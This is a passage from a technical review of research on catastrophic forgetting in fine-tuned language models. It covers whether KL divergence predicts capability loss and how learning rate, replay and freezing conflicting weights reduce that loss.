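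Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in ordinary language, but much closer together. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to degrade after about step 100. Retraining on both languages from the step-100 checkpoint restored French almost at once. From checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, relearning took nearly as long as for a model that had never seen French. Pretraining had lasted 100,000 steps with the same batch size, so fine-tuning on 1% as much text erased most of the advantage of having learned French. In two larger coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the separation between losing the behaviour and losing the representations appeared only in limited cases.

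Facts show a similar pattern. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts during fine-tuning, so they must have survived the collapse. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered on its own.

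Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to training moving the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the facts but largely preserves the differences between them. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause the lasting damage. To test this, they removed the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts, including those that had stayed lost after the training on real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

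### What would count as erasure

One failed repair is weak evidence of erasure, because another may work. Slow relearning is also ambiguous. When Luo and colleagues retrained their grammar models on the full set of rules, the lowest-level rules took longer to return than they had taken to learn from scratch, even while the representations were intact, because the retraining first had to undo the suppression. The models relearned the three higher levels much faster than an untrained network learned them, but from the latest checkpoint this was true only of the top level. This test used a single run.

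Successful repairs need careful interpretation too, because material that seems unrelated to an ability may share representations with it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks that recovered a deliberately removed concept after fine-tuning on unrelated material. The weights moved almost straight back along the path of the removal, which random drift would be unlikely to produce. The removal had left some knowledge of the concept in the networks.

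The strongest evidence that an ability was erased rather than hidden would be a model that fails to recover it with prompts, prefilled openings or unrelated training, and then relearns it no faster than a similar model that never had it. The small bilingual model nearly meets the second condition for French. Nobody has made that comparison for Llama-70B, so its incomplete recovery after full-weight training could mean either that some of its mathematical ability was erased or that it needed more retraining.

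## Which measure of distance predicts the loss

Developers would like to know how much performance a model will lose before they change it. Under claim 1, a single measure of distance from the prior is enough to predict this loss, whichever method moved the model. The best evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who wanted to explain why RL harms a model's other abilities less than SFT does.

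### The experiments behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on three separate tasks, which were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, which controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they collected correct answers from stronger models. For RL on the language tasks, they used the GRPO algorithm without a KL penalty and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

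The outcome of a single run depends heavily on its settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and the old ones. The RL models kept their average score on six general benchmarks almost unchanged as they improved at the new task. The SFT models' scores fell substantially, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones.

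Finding out what predicts these losses takes hundreds of complete training runs, which would require too much compute with language models. The researchers therefore built a small test called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" are both correct for a picture of a 4. The network can be perfectly accurate in many ways, much as a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, with 500 images for each task, then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

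The SFT runs used arbitrary but correct labels. One version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. The RL runs rewarded any digit of the right parity. Using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, the researchers plotted forgetting against many measures of change and fitted a quadratic curve to each. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

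| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Although all the output measures use only images from the new task, the SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve when plotted against forward KL, as did runs with different arbitrary labels. The Fisher-weighted measure did much worse, even though it weights each parameter by its importance to the old task. The ParityMNIST results are therefore a good reason to measure changes in outputs rather than weights. The gap between forward and reverse KL is too small to settle which is better in general.

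Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. They traced this apparent sparsity to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. When they trained in a finer format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

In the language-model experiments, a quadratic fit on forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates and point out that the errors average zero. But that is true of any least-squares quadratic with a constant term, so it isn't evidence that noise is the cause. The fit leaves over a quarter of the variation unexplained, even though it covers only one small model on three tasks.

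### Why RL stays close to the prior

Suppose a base model answers a prompt with A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. A and B are both correct. If a developer samples many answers and throws away the wrong ones, 80% of the rest are A and 20% are B. A model that learns these proportions is always right, and its reverse KL from the base model is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

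If the developer instead trains on examples that all say B, the model is also always right, but the reverse KL is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

The difference follows from a general rule. Let S be the set of correct answers and π₀(·|S) the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q||π₀) = ln(1/π₀(S)) + KL(q||π₀(·|S)).

The ln(1/π₀(S)) term is the minimum distance a model must move from the base model to always be right, here 0.69 nats. The other term is the extra distance it moves by preferring different correct answers from the ones the base model prefers. For B alone, this is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. SFT adds this extra distance whenever the examples differ in style from the model's own answers.

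Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO, ends at the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting point. Their proof treats training as a loop. Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers gives the nearest always-correct distribution, as in the example. Fitting the model to that distribution produces the policy for the next round of sampling. The proof makes several assumptions:

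- There is a finite set of possible answers, and each whole answer earns a reward of 0 or 1.
- The policies that the model can represent form an exponential family, a class with a convenient geometry, and every answer keeps some probability.
- The family includes a policy that is always right.
- Each fit is exact, or the errors over all rounds add up to a finite total.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have the required geometry. Two of the assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong. At best, the theorem describes a limit that training approaches.

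A real policy-gradient step is also only a small move towards the fit, and small moves can favour answers that are already likely. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable logit for each answer. Under exact policy gradient, A's logit at first rises four times as fast as B's, because A is four times as likely. By the time the model is 99% accurate, it gives A about 95.8% and B about 3.2%, while the nearest policy with that accuracy gives them 79.2% and 19.8%. The trained model's reverse KL is 0.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.64 at that accuracy. RL therefore doesn't reach the nearest policy, but it ends up much closer to the prior than a model trained on B.

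There is another gap between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor was forward KL. Forward KL is infinite for any policy that never gives the wrong answer, since the base model gave it half the time. To compare the two routes, each policy has to keep a small chance of error:

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
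| Base model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Base proportions kept, always right | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 | infinite |
| B alone, always right | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 | infinite |
| Base proportions kept, 99% right | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Mostly B, 99% right | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.16 | 3.20 |

Both measures rank the policies the same way at equal accuracy, but forward KL also grows as accuracy improves. If the policy that keeps the base proportions went from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, its forward KL would rise by another 1.15 nats, even though its preference between A and B had not changed. Forward KL is therefore most informative for comparing runs that have reached similar accuracy on the same task.

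Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation directly. For each ParityMNIST image, they computed the correct label distribution nearest to the network's original one, then ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. These are the strongest results for claim 1, because they change the distribution while keeping the training method, and the loss changes with the distribution. However, they ran both tests only on the small network.

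Lai and colleagues (2025) had attributed RL's advantage to negative examples, the wrong answers that training makes less likely, rather than to its on-policy data. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task. GRPO uses both on-policy data and negative examples, while "1–0 Reinforce" samples from the current model but trains only on the correct answers. SimPO uses negative examples but no on-policy data, and SFT uses neither. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so RL's advantage came from its on-policy data.

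Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why preferring B to A should damage some other task when both are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) works one out for a simple linear classifier in which each class has several interchangeable labels. Learning to favor the labels used in the training examples also shifts the boundary between the classes, so the classifier starts to get old questions wrong even though every training label was right. RL with exact gradients avoids this if the interchangeable labels start out equally likely, because they then stay equally likely.

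*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts one thing and the training example contains another. These tokens produce large updates, and they are common in SFT data but rare in the model's own samples. Leaving them out of the training loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. This does not necessarily contradict claim 1, because leaving out the tokens that conflict most with the prior should also keep the model closer to it.

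On-policy data may not be necessary to prevent forgetting either. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that when researchers choose settings for both retention and new-task performance, ordinary SFT causes far less forgetting than earlier papers found. Choosing settings only for new-task performance caused severe forgetting, even with a self-distillation method meant to be on-policy. This doesn't settle whether KL predicts the loss, because SFT tuned for retention may simply move the model less.

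### How many modes the prior has

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast between SFT and RL but explained it differently. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After SFT on a larger model's Countdown solutions, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzle but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

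The textbook expectation is the opposite, that RL should forget more than SFT. SFT penalises a model for missing anything its target covers, so the model should spread its probability widely and keep its old behaviour, while RL with a KL penalty lets it abandon parts of the target.

Chen and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how many modes, or separate peaks, the initial distribution has. They simulated this with one-dimensional bell curves. The ideal final distribution had an old peak at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. The stand-in for SFT trained on samples from the new peak, and the stand-in for RL trained on the model's own samples. They measured forgetting as how much overlap with the old peak was lost by the time overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

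A model with a single peak has to stretch or move it to reach the new target. With one peak, SFT lost 0.64 of the overlap and RL lost 0.70, as textbook theory predicts. The researchers then gave the model two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5. RL moved the nearer peak to the target and left the other largely intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. When they placed the target further away, RL also began to cause forgetting.

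If this picture is right, how much old behaviour a model loses when pushed depends on whether its prior already contains something close to the new behaviour. A model can move some distance with little loss if it has a suitable spare mode, but otherwise it loses old behaviour over the same distance. Chen and colleagues think real language models resemble the two-peak case, but they did not measure the modes of a real model.

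*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) develops the simulation into a theory. Its model is a mixture of an old component, which has a share β of the probability, and a new component, which has the rest. The model can forget in two ways. In "mass forgetting", β falls to zero, so the model stops using the old component even if that component is still perfect. In "old-component drift", the old component itself changes. This distinction resembles the one between hidden and erased abilities.

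For SFT on new data alone, when the two components do not overlap, the loss is

ln(1/(1 − β)) + KL(new data||new component).

Any probability β that the model puts on the old component therefore adds to the loss. The added loss is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at β = 0.75, and it reaches zero only at β = 0. Training therefore keeps lowering β even after the model has learned the new data perfectly. When the RL target gives the old behaviour a share α, the best value of β is α. RL can still disturb the old component, by an amount that depends on how much the components overlap. For bell curves of equal width, the overlap is exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The overlap is 0.135 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

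The comparison is partly circular, because the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data does not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that SFT also keeps the old behaviour if the training data includes some of it. With a KL penalty, the RL target includes the old behaviour because the optimum is a reweighted version of the prior. But in experiments by Shenfeld's and Chen's groups, RL mostly caused little forgetting even without a penalty, and the theory does not explain why.

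The mixture also has no prompts, so old and new answers compete for the same probability. A language model that has trained on chemistry, however, can answer a history question without giving up any chemistry answers. If training on chemistry makes it forget history, the cause has to be the weights that the two subjects share, which the theory mostly leaves out.

### Where KL gives the wrong answer

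Chen and colleagues checked the KL hypothesis on their two smallest models. In "Self-SFT", a model trains on correct answers it wrote before training. The table gives forward KL on the new task, estimated from 100 examples, and the average loss on other tasks in percentage points. The KL figures are presumably totals over whole answers, because they are so large.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT: KL / loss | SFT: KL / loss | GRPO: KL / loss |
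|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

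In every row, GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest loss. KL is much less useful for choosing between the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six rows, the version with the higher KL has the smaller loss, though one of those differences is only about a point. The correlation between KL and loss across all runs is 0.52.

Distance predicts the loss less well when the tasks differ. Qwen lost 0.9 points after moving 34.9 nats when it learned Countdown with GRPO, but it lost 14.0 points after moving only 3.0 nats in Self-SFT on MMLU. Differences in answer length may account for part of this, as may forward KL's tendency to grow with success on the new task. A safe number of nats for one task is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

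The Self-SFT results also qualify the oracle test. Correct samples from the initial model follow π₀(·|S), the distribution the theory recommends, yet models trained on them moved far from the initial model and forgot a lot. The researchers drew five answers per prompt and trained for two epochs, or passes through the data. This may have led the models to learn those particular answers too well and overshoot the distribution the answers came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, Qwen models forgot little or nothing and reached about the same accuracy as with SFT.

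*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested KL on a different kind of change, teaching a model new facts from documents. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained learns to make the same predictions without seeing the beginning. The training data came from KUP, a set of synthetic news stories, or BioASQ, a set of biomedical texts.

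The researchers measured the average KL per token between the original and trained models on the training text, for six training methods. They then correlated it with the losses on instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics:

| Model | Training data | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with maths loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
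| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On BioASQ, three of the four correlations are negative, meaning that models that moved further tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none comes close. The results don't confirm the KL hypothesis on realistic documents, but the study is too small to refute it.

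In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that post-training had improved most. The correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was 0.83 or more in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3 8B. A single KL value for the whole model can't show that coding will degrade while general knowledge is preserved.

Other distances have the same problem. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used maximum mean discrepancy, another way to compare two sets of samples. It compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's predictions on the student's own text. The drifts were almost identical, at 0.01093 for SFT and 0.01092 for distillation, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. *Mechanistic origins of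 catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the model's internal circuits instead. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL on science questions preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did, though it learned the task more slowly. The paper suggests that circuit damage may help explain forgetting where output KL does not.

Some researchers already use KL as a substitute for measuring forgetting. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *GFT* that SFT moves a model furthest from its base and also causes the most forgetting. But they tracked KL in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and measured the lost capabilities in Llama 3.2 3B, so their results do not test whether KL predicts forgetting.

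### Measuring distance on the old tasks

All these KL tests used the new task's prompts or training text. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring KL there. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and found that RL caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies to the current task, did not prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. They conclude that KL on a new task can be used as a proxy for KL on old ones only if the tasks are similar enough.

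For the old task's own prompts, Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and K is the forward KL over a whole answer, averaged over those prompts, then

change in average reward ≤ √(K/2).

The bound holds whatever method moved the model, but it guarantees little unless K is very small. It limits the fall in accuracy to 5 percentage points only if K is at most 0.005 nats, which is 0.000025 nats per token for a 200-token answer. Once K reaches 2 nats, the bound allows a fall of 100 points and so guarantees nothing. It also rises most steeply near K = 0, so it doesn't support claim 2's range of negligible loss.

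In practice, a model can exceed this limit by a wide margin and lose nothing, because many changes in wording leave an answer correct. For example, the students that learned to write like a pirate probably moved a long way on chat prompts but mostly kept their abilities. KL includes changes in both style and substance, so a large KL on the old tasks does not necessarily mean a large loss of capability, although a small KL guarantees that little is lost.

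Shenfeld and colleagues have a practical reason to measure KL on the new task, which is that nobody can list every old task a general-purpose model should keep. Their measure is still useful for comparing RL with SFT on the same model and task, where it has mostly ranked the two correctly. But it ranks different kinds of SFT poorly, and it doesn't give a fixed number of nats that a model can move before it degrades. The strict form of Claim 1, that equal distances mean equal losses, is therefore false. A developer who cares about particular abilities has to measure them directly, or at least measure KL on prompts that use them.

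## Training choices that change the loss

Claim 3 is that a model's tolerance does not depend on the data or the method that moved it. One way to test this is to teach a model the same task equally well under two recipes and compare the capabilities it loses. If one recipe does less damage, it may have moved the model less, which is consistent with claim 3. But if both recipes moved the model equally far and one did more damage, the model has no single limit, contrary to claim 3.

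### Learning in smaller steps

The learning rate is the easiest setting to vary. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compares SFT runs that differ only in learning rate and batch size, the number of examples used for each update. The higher rates are five or ten times the lower ones, and every run makes two passes through the data. The table gives percentage scores on the new task and on a set of other tasks.

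| Model and new task | New task: before | Low rate | High rate | Other tasks: before | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 60.0 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 56.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 44.0 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 40.7 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 29.0 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 45.7 | 41.8 | 24.9 |
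| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |

The high learning rate did far more damage in every row, and on MMLU the models also learned less with it. In the other three rows, the models scored between 1 and 4.4 points lower on the new task with the low rate than with the high one. The high rates for the Llama models follow the recipe of Chen and colleagues, who had found that SFT causes much more forgetting than RL. With the low rate, the 8B model learned MMLU as well through SFT as through RL and kept its other abilities at least as well, though RL still did less harm to the 1B model.

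On some tasks, a model could not improve much without losing capability elsewhere. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on questions from the American bar exam, the best SFT recipe that lost no more than 2 points elsewhere gained only 7.3 points, while a recipe that gained 23.3 points lost 9.9. Extra training at a low learning rate did not always make up the difference. On science questions, a third pass through the data added little, and the model still learned less than in two passes at a higher rate.

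In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same pattern in smaller models. They trained the models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes with worked clinical calculations, such as a patient's risk of stroke. The general score averages results on instruction following, school mathematics and coding.

| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
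|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

On average, the lower learning rate scored 2.4 points lower than the higher rate on MedCalc but 31 points higher on general ability. Even the lower rate probably did some harm, since averaging Gemma's fine-tuned weights with its original ones gave a general score of 76.4. Lin and colleagues also tried giving less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. At the higher rate, this raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points, but the lower rate alone had kept the general score at 69.2.

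Whether a learning rate is safe depends on the rest of the training setup. The rate that ruined these three models is the same as the "low" rate in the 8B instruction-following row of the first table, and half the low rate in the 8B MMLU row. The two studies used different models, data and batch sizes. Lin and colleagues point to the number of improbable tokens in each training example as one likely factor. By their theory, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so four times as many improbable tokens would halve it. In a test on classifying shopping results, models trained on bare labels tolerated the higher rate, while models trained on written-out reasoning did better with the lower one.

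### Why small steps do less damage

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on chat data at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six general tasks. Their internal representations had also rotated further from the original model's, measured by the average angle between the main directions of the two sets of activations.

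Several small updates can lower the training loss about as much as one large update while turning the representations less, because doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the turn but less than doubles the fall in the loss. Suppose a step of size s turns the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. One step of 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.48. Five steps of 0.1 lower it by 0.475, almost as much, but turn the representations by only 0.5. Even smaller steps would reduce the turn only slightly further, because in this example the turn can never be less than the fall in the loss.

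Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same diminishing returns from lowering the learning rate when they pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them to a fixed loss on Spanish. Once the rate was low, halving it again doubled the number of steps and brought no further benefit.

The theory of Lin and colleagues has a floor of this kind too. They treat fine-tuning as a series of moves towards the distribution of the training data, each covering a fraction λ of the remaining way on a log scale. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, they prove that

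rise in loss on old text ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate reduces λ and with it the second term, but the first term stays. The result is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that large steps must do harm, and the moves are an approximation to real SFT. It does say something about distance. The proof assumes that the model already predicts the old text well, in which case the rise in loss is nearly the forward KL on that text. A lower rate therefore lowers the limit on how far the model can move there.

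However, a low learning rate may not reduce how far the weights move. In the first row of the table above, the low-rate run took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the rate. With an Adam-type optimiser, its weights would have moved 1.6 times as far as in the high-rate run if the updates all pointed in the same direction, and about 0.57 times as far if their directions were random. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tracked weight drift by three different measures and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Claim 3 therefore looks false for distance in the weights, but a low rate may simply move the model less far in its representations or in its outputs on old text.

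### Mixing in old text

Replay means mixing some of the old training text into the new data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay a model needs. They pretrained five models, ranging from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on about 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, computer code and emails from the company Enron. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of replay from 0 to 5%.

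For each of the 1,500 runs, they took the checkpoint that best predicted unseen text of the new kind and measured its loss on pretraining text. The results fit the formula

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E,

where L₀ is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning, D the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of replay. The other five constants are fitted separately for each kind of text. More new text means more training steps and more forgetting, while a larger model forgets less. Replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp.

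For arXiv papers, the fitted values are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. For the smallest model and the largest amount of new text, D^β is about 175 and N^α is about 430,000, so without replay the middle term is 1523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62 nats per token. Adding E gives a rise of 0.68. Using 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger, which divides the middle term by about 4 and lowers the total to 0.22. The same calculation gives the other entries below. Because the published constants are rounded, the middle term could be off by up to a fifth.

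| Share of replay | Rise in loss, 41 million parameters (nats) | Rise in loss, 1.27 billion parameters (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. That overstates the benefit for the small model here, which would still suffer a quarter of the forgetting that replay can affect. The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, or about 0.015 nats on a loss of 3 nats. This is small compared with 0.68 nats, but not compared with the 0.04 nats by which 1% replay reduces the largest model's loss. The formula extrapolates well. After being fitted to models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million tokens of new text, it predicted the loss of the two larger models on more text to within 0.83%.

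The constant E is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text and has little to do with the new task. Pretraining ends by gradually lowering the learning rate, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of the benefit. Training only on more pretraining text at that rate would have the same effect.

These results are a fairly direct test of claim 3, because the share of replay hardly changed how well the models learned the new text. The increase in loss also depends on the kind of text. By the fitted formula, training on 30 million tokens of school-style mathematics problems without replay would raise the smallest model's loss by 1.8 nats, while the same amount of Wikipedia would raise it by less than 0.2. If 1% of the training tokens are replayed from old text, the increase for mathematics falls to about 0.12 nats.

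Replay shortens the distance measured on old text, because it limits how much the model changes there while leaving it free to change on the new task. A model that learns the new task equally well with and without replay should move about as far on that task's prompts in both cases. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on those prompts, so by their measure replay reduces the loss at a given distance instead of shortening the distance.

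### What replay costs

In experiments by Bethune and colleagues, the main drawback of replay was the extra training steps, and when new text was scarce, replay slightly improved learning. When replay made up too large a share of training, the model saw too little new text. Replay doesn't need much old text. One run with 1% replay used only about 600,000 tokens, though longer runs that repeated a small sample many times began to overfit to it.

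Outsiders rarely have a model's pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues used models to generate a substitute. When given only the start-of-document marker, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a Python program. They then trained the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and penalized its forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

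Replay can also make a model forget more than it would with no replay, as happened when Marek and colleagues used pretraining text from Olmo 3 instead and trained on it in the ordinary way. A KL penalty on the same text worked well. Ordinary training on another model's pretraining text adds one more new task, whereas the penalty only keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

In the English and Spanish experiments, replay also made high learning rates usable, so the models reached the target loss sooner without the usual forgetting. Part of the limit still seems to come from the model itself. Even with replay, a model of 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that decline.

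### Updates that oppose old knowledge

Small steps and replay both work without anyone knowing which updates do the damage. The gradient of a loss, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, gives a way to find out. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new task and g_old the gradient on something the model already knows. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η · g_new, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the old loss therefore changes by about

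−η · (g_old · g_new),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, learning the new task also helps the old one. If it is negative, the old loss rises.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its old and new losses are g_old = (2, −1) and g_new = (−1, −1). Multiplying the gradients weight by weight gives −2 and +1. The sum is −1, and because it is negative, a gradient step on the new loss raises the old loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the step lowers the new loss by 0.2 and raises the old loss by 0.1. All the harm comes from the first weight. If training freezes that weight and moves only the second, by the same total distance of 0.14, the old loss falls by 0.14, but the new loss also falls by only 0.14 instead of 0.2.

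Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested for this conflict in five Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model four sets of multiple-choice questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and checked which of the others it forgot. Among the known questions whose gradients opposed the training, they compared the third that opposed it most with the third that opposed it least. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. Models forgot more of the first group in all 20 combinations of model and question set, though the difference was small for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions (12.6% versus 11.1%).

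This is weaker evidence for conflict than it looks, because the sum depends on the gradients' sizes as well as their directions. A question tends to have a large gradient when the model is unsure of the answer, so answers the model got right by luck or by a narrow margin would tend to land in the first group. Those answers would flip easily under almost any training. Comparing questions whose gradients are equally large but point with or against the update would separate the two explanations.

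Yang and colleagues then froze every weight whose product was negative, as in the two-weight example. This was usually between half and three quarters of the weights. The models forgot nothing and learned at least as many new answers as with ordinary training, but the method had used the same questions it was then tested on. In a fairer test, the method used about half of the known questions, and forgetting was measured on the rest. The table shows the percentages of new questions learned and held-out old questions forgotten for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

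| Method | MMLU: learned / forgotten | Medical exam: learned / forgotten | Common sense: learned / forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.3 / 26.0 | 29.5 / 50.4 | 31.6 / 22.8 |
| Replay | 23.2 / 14.4 | 17.6 / 20.4 | 25.7 / 6.8 |
| Freezing conflicting weights | 26.4 / 10.9 | 34.5 / 11.6 | 54.0 / 4.4 |

Freezing did not reduce new learning here, but it requires a sample of the knowledge to be protected and extra computation to obtain the old gradients. Replay reduced new learning by up to two fifths, far more than in the experiments of Bethune and colleagues, who continued each run until it had learned the new text as well as it could. Replay may have increased the number of steps needed in both studies, which would have lengthened training in theirs and left some new knowledge unlearned in this one.

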